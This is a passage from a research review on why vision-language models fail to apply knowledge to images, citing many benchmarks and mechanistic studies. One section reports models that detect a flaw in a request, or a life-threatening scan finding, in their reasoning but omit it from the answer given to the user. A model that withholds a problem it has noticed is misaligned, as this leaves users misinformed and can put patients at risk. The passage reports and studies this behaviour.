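| All other errors | 26.6% | 33.8% |

The two methods work very differently. One gives the model part of the answer as a cue, with no time to think, and the other only lets it think before answering. If many errors happen because the model fails to retrieve a stored fact, both methods should succeed on the same questions, and they largely did.

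But some answers are easier to guess, and both a first token and 16 attempts would help a model guess them. Sok and colleagues also treat success with thinking as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, but Calderon and colleagues excluded thinking from their encoding test because a model can use it to reach an answer in other ways. The cue also corrected 27% to 34% of the errors that thinking did not, which means either that 16 attempts missed many stored facts or that the first token made many answers easier to guess.

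Starting the answer with a random token lowered accuracy in every model, and starting it with a plausible but wrong token lowered accuracy in the Llama models. Another test compared how confidently a model continued the start of the correct answer and the start of a wrong answer of the same kind that it had rated about equally likely. For an Olympic host city, these might be the starts of "Paris" and "London". Four models continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. So the models responded to something beyond the kind of answer required, though on many questions they continued the wrong start more confidently.

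Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Knowing Without Naming*, which tested whether models could name a word from its definition. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21 when the correct word was "unilateralism". When told that the word began with *u*, it answered correctly 20 times out of 20. Across six models, giving the correct first letter for English words they had persistently failed to name raised success by 50 percentage points compared with letting them try again without it. The researchers acknowledge that their controls cannot distinguish retrieving a word from searching among the words that fit both the letter and the definition. The models' own reports did not resolve this, because their claims to have a word on the tip of the tongue did not distinguish the words they could recognise from those they could not.

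### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can check exactly what its training text contained. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by teaching small models facts about fictional countries.

The researchers started with two copies of the same model. They trained one on 1,000 capitals written as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B". They trained the other on the same capitals, written both as statements and in four other forms, including a question and a short label, "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as plain statements. They tested 300 of the new capitals by giving each copy the start of a line to complete.

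| Start of the line | Copy trained on statements only | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The second line looks like an item in a list, and neither copy had seen that exact form. Both had learned the new capitals equally well by every measure the researchers tried, but one could not produce any of them from the list. Training it four times as long on the new statements made no difference. Earlier practice with other forms helped, even when the practice was inaccurate. A copy that had studied the short label with the wrong capitals still retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from the list.

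The last few words before the answer mattered most. In a version with five kinds of fact, ending the list item with "is" instead of a colon raised the score for capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Adding an irrelevant 30-token passage before the request did not change which forms worked.

Jang and colleagues traced this to the model's internal state just before it answers, a set of numbers computed from everything it has read so far. When they put the state from a successful request into a failing one, the score rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a request about another country worked almost as well, so the state cannot have supplied the answer. It seems to have enabled the model to give the answer.

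This is the cleanest evidence for the first explanation, because the researchers controlled everything the models learned about the new countries, but it is also the furthest from practice. Most of the detailed work used a model with 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A somewhat larger and newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, retrieved 60.3% of the capitals from the list without any help. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two phrasings of the same question in any of their 13 models. Strong models are therefore unlikely to fail because of a detail like a colon, though they still have trouble with reversed questions.

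Further training can also change how well ordinary models access facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after further training on example answers, while its multiple-choice score hardly changed. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers, and accuracy on facts absent from this training rose by about 27% on average, measured as a relative increase. Without the training, the models could usually reach the same answers when given 256 attempts at each question, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. The training brought no real gain on a much harder set of questions, which the models had rarely answered correctly to begin with.

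### Why an image may not supply a cue

A model computes its internal state from its input, and training links particular states to particular continuations. The model produces a fact when the input leads to a state close enough to those from which it learned to produce that fact. The question "What is aliasing?" is a strong cue because the word "aliasing" repeatedly comes before explanations of sparse sampling in the training text.

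The plot of an RR Lyrae star contains no such word, and neither did the physical prompt. For the model to recall aliasing, the spacing of the dots had to affect the backbone much as the words "measured every few days" would. The second explanation addresses whether images can trigger recall in this way. The spacing and the star's short period then had to trigger recall of aliasing together, since neither is a strong cue alone. Short periods come up in many discussions of RR Lyrae stars that have nothing to do with sampling.

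The models did better with tables, which fits this explanation because a table gives the dates as text. But the more exact numbers in a table would have helped even if this explanation were wrong. The quasar example also fits, because the names H-alpha and H-beta are strong cues for the visible light of nearby galaxies but weak cues for Lyman-alpha.

An image also tends to reverse the order in which a model learned a fact. A textbook usually introduces aliasing and then describes what it does to a signal, and a knowledge check follows the same order. A plot shows the result, and the model has to supply the cause. This resembles the reverse questions about the bassist and the band. Models had more trouble answering those questions but no more trouble with recognition, and Ren and colleagues' appearance prompt turned the light-curve problem into something close to recognition. The resemblance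 is loose, however, because Calderon and colleagues reversed two names in a sentence, whereas many different causes can make a plot look scattered.

### From single facts to physical effects

All these studies of recall ask for one fact, and the question makes clear which one. Even a model that cannot name the bassist has been asked for the bassist. A question about a light curve doesn't mention aliasing, so the model has to notice that aliasing is relevant and then work out how an RR Lyrae star would look under it. Recalling the definition of aliasing accomplishes neither step. Thinking may help with trivia because the question specifies what to recall, while a plot may offer no such guidance.

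The best reply comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), who studied multi-step science problems in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, extract individual facts from the written reasoning of various models, then added these facts to the problems. With the facts supplied, ordinary models outperformed by 10% or more versions of themselves that had extra training in reasoning. Facts taken from the reasoning-trained version helped the ordinary model even when it already knew them. Poor recall therefore seems to hold models back on real problems as well as trivia.

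But the facts came from another model's attempt at the problem, so that model had already judged them relevant. Adding them to the prompt removes the need both to recall them and to notice their relevance, so the experiment cannot show which was difficult. Li and colleagues' own results also point to failures of reasoning. They selected 1,260 problems that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini solved with a large thinking budget but not with a small one. Human reviewers attributed 90% of the wrong answers in a sample to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This rate is not typical, because the problems were chosen to require long reasoning, but supplying facts alone would probably not have solved them.

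A defender of the first explanation could answer that noticing relevance *is* recall, because recall means that the right fact comes up at the right moment. This is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any failure to use an effect would then count as a failure of recall. Recall still could not be the problem if a model mentioned aliasing while thinking about a plot and then called the star an active galaxy anyway. Some prompts may also interfere with recall. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports this effect for worked examples, though the result bears more directly on the fourth explanation.

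None of these studies tested whether a model that can explain a physical effect recalls it when the effect appears in an image. For the RR Lyrae stars, a useful start would be to record how often each model mentions sparse sampling before choosing a label, and how often it then chooses correctly.

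## Second explanation: the image does not connect to the knowledge

If a model never mentions sparse sampling when it looks at a light curve, it may have failed to recall aliasing, or the plot may not have cued that knowledge. According to the second explanation, the backbone learned about aliasing from words, and the image encoder's output is too inaccurate, or too unlike words, to activate what it learned.

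This explanation has two versions. In the first, the model misreads the image or attaches a quantity to the wrong object, so it should also make mistakes when asked what the image shows. In the second, the model recognises what the image shows, but too late in its computation to retrieve the relevant knowledge, so it should name things correctly and still get questions about them wrong.

### The same physics in words and in pictures

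*SEEPHYS PRO* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for misreading with 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. The first version describes everything in words. The second uses a diagram to show the structure of the system, such as how the parts of a circuit connect, but leaves the quantities in the text. The third also labels the diagram with the quantities. The fourth is a single image containing the labelled diagram and the handwritten problem. The physics and the answer stay the same, so a model that used images as effectively as words would score about the same on all four.

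| Correct answers | Words only | Structure in image | Quantities in image too | Everything in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 49.2% | 46.1% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| High-school students | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% |

GPT-5.4 answered 800 of the problems, and Claude, Gemini and the 100 Chinese students answered the other 200. The students did slightly better with a diagram than without one, so the images were legible.

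Average scores fell most, by 7.4 points, when the labelled quantities moved into the picture, compared with about 3 points at each of the other two steps. Oddly, one small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored 17.5 points higher with a diagram than with words alone. Without that model, the average drop was 4.5 points when the structure moved into the picture and 7.3 when the quantities did, so moving the quantities still lowered scores more.

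Some of the errors come from misreading the diagram. In one problem, a charged particle curves through a magnetic field and leaves at an angle marked on the diagram as 60°. The model used the right law for the particle's circular path but measured the angle from the wrong line, so its answer for the speed was 1.7 times too high. Another problem asks for the speed of silver atoms that pass through a rotating drum. The model misread the drum's radius and a mark on its rim, and answered about 3,180 metres per second instead of 450. Testing the model's knowledge of either law would not have revealed a problem.

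Annotators sorted the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude by type and found mostly faulty physical reasoning in the text versions. In the more visual versions, the models also misread structures, numbers and handwriting. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 made a similar mistake with the quasar spectrum when they picked out real peaks but gave them the wrong names.

### How much of the loss comes from the image

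Xiang and colleagues also looked at only the problems that each model had solved in words. When these were presented as full images, GPT-5.4 solved 64.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 57.4%. This comes close to measuring the gap, because each model had already shown that it could do the physics. But selecting problems by a single success exaggerates the loss. Some of those successes were lucky, so a second run on the same text would also have fallen below 100%. GPT-5.4 in particular ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between runs.

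In the opposite cases, a model failed a problem in words but solved it as an image. The number of these cases, which can be calculated from the published percentages, gives an idea of how much luck was involved.

| | Problems | Solved in words, failed as image | Failed in words, solved as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 800 | 190 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 63 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 32 | 23 |

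If answers changed between formats only by chance, the last two columns would be about equal. For Gemini they nearly are, so most of its apparent loss may be chance. Claude lost almost eight problems for each one it gained, which chance cannot explain. GPT-5.4 falls in between. A diagram may also have made some problems easier, as it seems to have done for the students. If so, some of the changes in the right-hand column were not due to chance.

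### Errors that remain when the model reads correctly

Misreading explains only part of the accuracy that models lose when they work from images. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 7.2 points on average when the models received them as images of text. The researchers checked wrong answers to the image versions and found that the model had read the text correctly in 92% of them. Poor reading can therefore have caused only a small part of the errors, though the model would have failed some of these problems in any format.

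Models may fail partly because they do less work when a problem arrives as a picture. According to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when solving school arithmetic problems from text, but only 32 when solving them from images. Across 5,245 errors from several models and tests, calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of errors with images and 11.1% of errors with text, while the shares due to faulty recall and faulty reasoning hardly changed. In these tests, the image seems to have made models skip their working, which is a different problem from losing access to what they know.

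Pictures of objects cause a larger loss of accuracy than pictures of text. *TokenSwap* (2026) describes a test that replaces words in a question with pictures of the things they name. Replacing one word lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, and replacing several lowered it by around 20. Keeping all the words and adding blank white images left accuracy within one point of the text-only score. The loss therefore came from having to extract a concept from a picture, rather than from a longer or more cluttered prompt.

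### Recognising a thing without recalling facts about it

A model can fail a question about a pictured object because it does not recognise the object, does not know the fact, or cannot connect the two. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the third cause. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on photographs of landmarks, food and everyday objects, and on handwritten digits. They kept a question only if the model correctly named the pictured object and also answered correctly when the question named the object. They dropped any question that the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as random noise.

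They then asked each remaining question in two ways. One version named the object and came with an uninformative image. The other came with the photograph and referred to the object only by a phrase like "the landmark in the image". The models answered 84.7% of the questions correctly when given the name and 42.1% when given the photograph.

This comparison has the control that the physics problems lacked. The models had already answered every question correctly once, and their accuracy fell to 84.7% when they were asked again with the name in the question and a different picture. Replacing the name with a photograph lowered accuracy by about another 43 points. A model that could recognise a handwritten 5, and could work out 5 + 17, often could not add 17 to "the digit in the image". Accuracy on such sums was 98.7% when the question gave the digit and 31.3% when only the image showed it.

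### The two-hop account

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, propose a mechanism for failures of this kind. A backbone processes its input in a fixed series of stages called layers, usually several dozen, each of which works on the output of the one before. Earlier research on text models found that the early layers do much of the work of retrieving facts about whatever the text names. If someone types "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?", the following happens:

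1. The name enters the first layer as words.
2. The early layers retrieve facts associated with it, including Argentina.
3. The later layers select the fact that the question asks for.

To answer "In which country is this?" about a photograph of the glacier, the model must first work out that the picture shows the Perito Moreno Glacier and then retrieve the country. The image vectors are quite unlike word vectors. In three LLaVA-family models, which join an existing image encoder to an existing backbone with fairly little further training, the average similarity between the two was only 0.06 to 0.08. A similarity of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean no relation. The backbone needs many layers to turn the image vectors into something like the glacier's name. By then the layers that would have retrieved "Argentina" have already run, and the computation does not return to them.

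To test this, the researchers showed 14 models photographs from Wikipedia and asked each model to name the main subject. They discarded any photograph the model got wrong, and continued until it had 1,000 questions about subjects it had recognised. They then compared its answers with those of its backbone, which was given the subject's name in text. If a model had no separate backbone, they compared it with the same model working from text. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with photographs. The table shows results for seven of them, with and without an instruction to write out their reasoning first.

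| Correct answers | From the name | From the photo | From the name, with reasoning | From the photo, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |

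Losses varied widely around the average. The LLaVA models lost more than a third of their correct answers, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only three or four points. So this explanation accounts for a severe problem in some designs and at most a mild one in others.

### What happened when researchers supplied the missing step

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the cause with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one input into its processing of another to see whether the answer changes. Jang and colleagues used the same method with requests for a country's capital.

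For each of three LLaVA models, the researchers chose 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly from the photograph but its backbone had answered correctly from the name. They ran the backbone on the name and copied the output of its early layers into the same layers of the vision model, which then answered 35% of the questions correctly on average. Copying the output to random positions in the input corrected 16%. Feeding the vision model's own activity from later layers back into earlier ones, which ought to let it retrieve the fact on a second attempt, corrected only 13%.

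The missing output of the early layers evidently matters, but the 35% figure needs careful interpretation. The method placed each copy where it estimated the copy would push the model hardest towards the backbone's answer, and the researchers reported the range of layers that worked best. The copied activity may also have contained the answer itself, because those layers retrieve facts. If it did, the experiment shows that the vision model lacked the fact at that stage, but not that late recognition was the reason. The weak result from feeding later activity back in is some evidence against this explanation, because that is the remedy the explanation most directly suggests.

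Better evidence on timing comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether some information can be read from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained one at every layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object a photograph showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose performance dropped little or not at all with photographs, the probes did well from the earliest layers. These two models also relied on the same early layers whether they received a name or a picture.

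Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL both had a great deal of training on images and text together. Gemma's developers trained it on both from the beginning. Qwen2.5-VL has a separate encoder and backbone, like the LLaVA models, but its developers trained the combined model on more than 4 trillion tokens. The amount of joint training therefore seems to matter more than the design, though five models are too few to establish this.

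Many of the models did better when they wrote out some reasoning, as this explanation predicts. Each word a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so once it has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers can retrieve facts just as they would from a typed question. Pixtral-Large nearly caught up with its backbone, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash caught up completely. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve, partly because it often didn't answer in the required format.

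### Models that reason before they answer

If writing down the name solves the problem of late recognition, models that reason at length should fail mainly when they write down the wrong name. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, found this in four recent models, using 1,257 picture questions about people, places and works of art. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers followed a misidentification. When the researchers replaced the picture with the correct name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Giving the models the name would therefore have fixed about two thirds of all the errors, although a second attempt without it might also have fixed some of them.

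The researchers also examined what leads a model to the right name. They took questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time and inserted a sentence into a failed chain of reasoning, just before the first wrong guess. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points over inserting nothing, while a distinctive detail raised it by 13.3 points. In a painting of two bearded men, for example, the distinctive detail was a pair of keys, the traditional attribute of Saint Peter.

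Each detail was a strong verbal cue, because they had kept only those from which another model could name the subject without seeing the picture. The first two explanations are hard to tell apart here. The model had the knowledge and the keys were in the image, but it did not reliably connect the two until the word "keys" appeared in its reasoning. In a light curve, the corresponding detail would be that the points are days apart.

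But a name helps only if the model knows the fact being asked about. *GraphSeer* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions such as which team a pictured footballer plays for, with 500 questions from each of two databases.

| | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| Named the subject of the photo | 35% | 47% |
| Answered from the photo | 6% | 11% |
| Answered when the question gave the name | 8% | 14% |
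| Answered from the photo with facts about the closest match in the database | 15% | 22% |

The researchers cite this as an instance of the two-hop problem, but giving the model the name added only two or three points. Giving it other facts about the person or thing that best matched the photo, but not the answer itself, helped much more. Most of these answers were too obscure for the model to produce even from the name, so a better connection to the image would have changed little.

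### Information that weakens on the way to the answer

Recognising a glacier is a different task from recognising a physical effect. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested something closer to the second by showing models simulated videos and asking whether the events were physically possible. In an impossible video, a falling ball might stop in mid-air or pass through a solid obstacle. On one set of 4,096 videos, no model scored above 54%. Guessing would give 50%, and people score about 80%.

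The researchers then trained small classifiers, slightly more complex than linear probes, to tell possible videos from impossible ones using only the internal activity of nine open models. Using the image encoder's output, the best classifier for one model was right 85% of the time, and those for two others reached 80% and 71%. Using activity from the last layer of the backbone, the classifiers did worse for all nine models but stayed above chance, so the information had weakened but not disappeared. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle lies between vision and language, not in the encoder.

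That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The videos came from only 16 scenes, and the classifiers were trained on labelled examples from the same scenes. A classifier could have learned that a ball in a certain place meant "impossible" even if the encoder held no information about gravity. The last layer of a backbone is where the model prepares its next word, so some loss of visual detail there is normal. On a harder set of realistic videos, the classifiers could not beat chance with activity from either the encoder or the backbone, which suggests that the encoders had not captured the information needed. The result is best read as evidence that a model can have useful visual information early on and still answer without using it.

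Puzzles from a physics game show a similar contrast in behaviour. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* compares people and models on the same 28 levels, with four attempts at each. People passed 61% of the time. The best model that worked from pictures solved 9 levels (32%). Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 (82%) when it also received a text description of the state of everything in the game. Models evidently had the knowledge of mechanics, but pictures alone were not enough for them to use it.

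But this kind of text description also gives exact values that a player would have to estimate from the screen. Tables of brightness measurements had the same advantage over plots. Even with the description, only Gemini beat the human average, so the picture was not the only obstacle for the other models.

### The case against blaming perception

Some researchers think perception is blamed too readily for visual errors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) notes that most proposed remedies assume the model cannot yet use the relevant evidence in the image. The model may instead take in the evidence and still give the usual answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that when models answer questions about edited images wrongly, they very often give the answer that would have been right for the original, especially on counting questions.

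*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of animals that had the wrong number of legs. Three small models almost never counted the legs correctly. The researchers then redrew each picture from the activity it produced in the last layer of each model's backbone, using an image generator trained only on real photographs. The wrong number of legs reappeared in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. Training on real photographs would not lead the generator to add an extra leg, so the information must have survived through the backbone.

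The opposite failure, in which a model answers from the image when asked for general knowledge, is even harder to explain by poor perception. When shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image and give the usual colour, a model answered "red". It had the knowledge that watermelons are normally green on the outside, and it had perceived this one correctly. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman et al., 2026) found the same failure with 469 recoloured objects. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, five models were right 92% to 96% of the time if shown an ordinary picture, but only 18% to 56% of the time if shown a blue strawberry.

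Lietzow and colleagues traced the correct answers to 2.5% to 4.8% of the models' attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the input to another. When they disabled these heads in cases where a model had correctly given the usual colour despite the picture, 68% to 96% of the answers switched to the colour in the picture. When the question was about the picture itself, disabling the heads changed fewer than 8% of the answers. These models therefore describe the image by default and need an extra step to use stored knowledge that contradicts it. A model could read a plot correctly and still fail to take that step.

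These results are strong evidence against misreading as a general explanation, but they do not show that the image connects properly to the backbone. Li, Li and colleagues also gave six models the same odd facts as sentences, for example that the horse has five legs. When told to rely on the evidence, the models did so 73.9% of the time when it was a sentence and 45.7% when it was a picture. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time with either. The models lack a reliable way to act on something they have seen, which is close to what the second explanation claims.

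The experiments were also limited to models with at most 10 billion parameters and to coarse features, such as colour and number of legs. Li, Li and colleagues chose these features because encoders capture them well. They accept that encoders tend to discard fine detail, which includes the exact position of a dot on a crowded plot.

### What this explains about the stars

For the light curves, misreading is the more useful version of the explanation. A model has to read the spacing of the points from the time axis before it can consider aliasing. Reading quantities from an image is also the step at which models lost the most on the physics problems. Misreading is consistent with the better results from tables and from the appearance prompt, which stated in words that the sampling was sparse.

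Other results from Ren and colleagues' benchmark also fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was correct in 87.4% of cases when judging whether a spectrum belonged to an active galaxy with broad emission lines, which are visible in the shape of the peaks. It was correct in only 55.8% when it had to sort galaxies into four classes by comparing the strengths of several lines, and the other models mostly failed at this task altogether. The second task has more possible answers and requires more astronomy, so the drop is not all due to trouble reading the spectra.

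Late recognition explains much less of the failure on the light-curve test. The prompt named all five classes in words, so the early layers already had access to facts about RR Lyrae stars. For late recognition to be the cause, the model would have to work out that the points are days apart only after running the layers that could have retrieved what it knows about aliasing. Nobody has tested this. The small losses of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that leading models have largely overcome the problem for landmarks and people, at least when they write out their reasoning. The light-curve test may have prevented them from doing so by asking for the label first.

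Neither version can account for the whole failure. Gemini found most of the RR Lyrae stars in the same plots when given the appearance prompt, so it could see the scatter. A model that reads the spacing correctly also still has to infer what the spacing means. Asking each model how far apart the points were, before asking for a class, would have shown how often it read the spacing correctly.

Reading the quasar spectrum similarly involves locating the peaks and then identifying them. A list of exact wavelengths would have removed any error in locating the peaks, but GPT-5.2 would still have had to identify the one near 5,000 Å as carbon.

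## Third explanation: the model notices but answers the question as posed

A model may notice an effect but leave it out because the user asked about something else. The first two explanations assume that a model that never mentions an effect did not notice it.

On this view, the failure comes from the training after pretraining, which mostly rewards a model for doing what the user asked. Raters may find an answer unhelpful if it disputes the request or adds an unwanted warning. Over many examples, the model learns to carry out requests rather than question them. If this is right, there should be signs that the model noticed the problem, for example in its written reasoning or internal activity, and it should point out the problem when the user invites it to.

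### Requests with a hidden flaw

The best-known evidence comes from Yan and colleagues' 654 images with flawed requests, which fall into four kinds. A request may concern an object that isn't in the picture, such as a frying pan when the stove is empty, or it may fit several objects equally well. It may depend on a detail the image contradicts, as when a user asks for a lipstick's brand and the web page gives two. Or it may be impossible, like moving a sofa through a doorway that is too narrow.

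The table shows how often two OpenAI models raised the flaw on their own and how often they answered correctly when asked about it directly.

| Flaw | Images | GPT-4o, on its own | GPT-4o, asked | o3, on its own | o3, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 142 | 44.4% | 90.1% | 28.2% | 96.5% |
| Ambiguous request | 82 | 37.0% | 95.1% | 37.8% | 97.6% |
| Contradiction | 272 | 32.4% | 28.7% | 25.4% | 75.4% |
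| Impossible task | 158 | 31.6% | 89.8% | 41.8% | 78.5% |
| All | 654 | 35.4% | 65.1% | 31.5% | 83.5% |

The direct questions were easier to pass than they look, because all questions of the same kind had the same right answer. The answer was always no for missing objects ("is it present?") and impossible tasks ("can it be done?"), and always yes for ambiguous requests and contradictions. The paper reports 354 noes and 300 yeses, but the item counts imply 300 noes and 354 yeses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 96.5% on missing objects and 75.9% on impossible tasks, but 18.3% on ambiguous requests and 3.3% on contradictions. A model that said no to almost everything would get similar scores.

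o3 can't have passed this way, since it usually said no where no was right and yes where yes was right. But a model that always assumed the worst would have scored 100%, and without any flawless requests in the set, nobody can tell how often o3 would have reported a flaw that wasn't there.

The effect of asking GPT-4o directly depended on the kind of flaw. It did slightly worse on contradictions, which make up 42% of the set, but its score on the other three kinds combined rose from 38% to 91%.

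In another experiment, Yan and colleagues told the models to write their reasoning in one labelled field and their final answer in another. GPT-4o identified the flaw in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but mentioned it in its final answer in only 17.7%. For o3, the figures were 28.0% and 13.5%. Almost all of o3's drop came from cases where the flaw was a contradiction, which it identified in 40.8% of its reasoning but 5.9% of its answers. For the other kinds of flaw, the two rates were about the same.

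This is direct evidence that models sometimes notice a problem and leave it out of the answer. But the format may have encouraged this, since a model given separate fields for its reasoning and its answer may put any doubts about the lipstick in the first and only a brand name in the second. Without the two fields, GPT-4o had mentioned the flaw twice as often in its answers. The marking is also debatable. The rules accept an answer that covers every object the user might have meant, yet one published example of an omission is an answer that tells the user to shut down each of the several laptops mentioned in GPT-4o's reasoning.

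Giving the models permission to object helped only partly. A system message that described the model as cautious and willing to question requests raised o3 to 46.3% and GPT-4o to 50.6%. When the prompt allowed a clarifying question instead of an answer, o3 asked one 14% of the time and GPT-4o about half the time. When the prompt required a question, o3 asked about the flaw 94.6% of the time and GPT-4o 96.3%.

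Yan and colleagues conclude that the models had the ability and suppressed it to comply with the user. But requiring a model to ask a question implies that something is unclear, and in these images the flaw was often the obvious thing to ask about. A model might notice the flaw only while looking for a question to ask. The requirement therefore worked partly as a hint, and the experiment would need controls for that, starting with requests that had nothing wrong with them. Both models are also old by now, as the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and the o3 version from April 2025.

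### How many omissions follow a detection

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, supplies some of what was missing. It tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions from nine subjects, including physics and medicine. For five of the models, it scored the reasoning and the answer separately, without requiring a special format.

| | Flaw noted in reasoning | Flaw noted in answer | Noted flaws missing from answer |
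|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |

The five models detected flaws about equally often but differed greatly in how often they reported them to the user. That fits the third explanation, since developers train their models to respond in different ways.

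But the table also implies that most omissions had another cause. Claude noted a flaw but left it out of its answer in about 14% of all cases (0.51 × 0.28), while its answers missed the flaw in 60%. So Claude had noticed the flaw in only about a quarter of its omissions. For the other four models, the share was between a quarter and just over a third. In the remaining cases, the reasoning never mentioned the flaw. Some omissions may not be failures, because Li and colleagues counted a miss whenever a model corrected a flaw without saying so.

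They also tested seven models on 639 sound questions, each paired with a flawed version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro objected to fewer than 2% of the sound questions, so they did not object indiscriminately. Qwen3-VL-235B caught the most flaws, 58.8%, but it also objected to 18.8% of the sound questions.

On average, the 14 models pointed out 39.0% of contradictions within the text but only 12.4% of contradictions between two images. Reluctance to question the user should lower both rates, so trouble reading images probably accounts for part of the difference, although the edits to the images may also have been subtler than the edits to the text.

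### Findings nobody asked about

In all these tests, the request was faulty or incomplete. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested a case closer to a physical effect that the question doesn't mention. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as trapped air that was collapsing a lung. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

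Shin also gave 24 of the descriptions to stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 left out the second finding nearly every time under the narrow instructions, though only nine pairs of GPT-5's answers were usable for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases, and in 96% even when the prompt forbade mentioning other findings. In one answer, it wrote that it couldn't "ethically ignore" the finding.

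The descriptions stated the second finding in plain words, so poor vision can't explain these omissions. A narrow request can lead a model to leave an important fact out of its answer. The differences between developers again suggest that training matters.

It is less clear that the models noticed the finding and left it out. Shin compares the omissions to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on a task overlook something in plain view. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the lung because they had not noticed it. The request may similarly narrow what a model considers, which would be closer to a failure of recall than to leaving out something it had noticed.

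The length of the answer also mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5. It never mentioned the second finding when Shin asked one narrow question about the nodule. When Shin asked three questions, all about the nodule, it wrote more and mentioned the finding in 88% of cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned it, however many questions Shin asked.

A test with real images had a similar result. Shin placed a small star or disc on 12 chest images and asked models either to count the ribs or to describe everything, including anything artificial. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs but almost always mentioned it in its descriptions. But asking about artificial objects was a hint, and GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none.

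### True and false premises

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process video, sound and text together, and included questions with true premises from the start. It used 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long, with four questions per clip. For one clip, a question asks what colour a woman's dress is when a man faces someone in a maroon polo shirt. A second, otherwise identical question describes the shirt as blue, which is false. The other two questions form a similar pair, one with a true detail about the sound and one with a false detail. Each question has four ordinary answer options, plus one stating that a visual detail in the question is incorrect and one stating that an audio detail is incorrect.

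| | True visual premise, answered correctly | False visual premise, rejected | True audio premise, answered correctly | False audio premise, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 57–75% | 7–16% | 54–72% | 0–7% |
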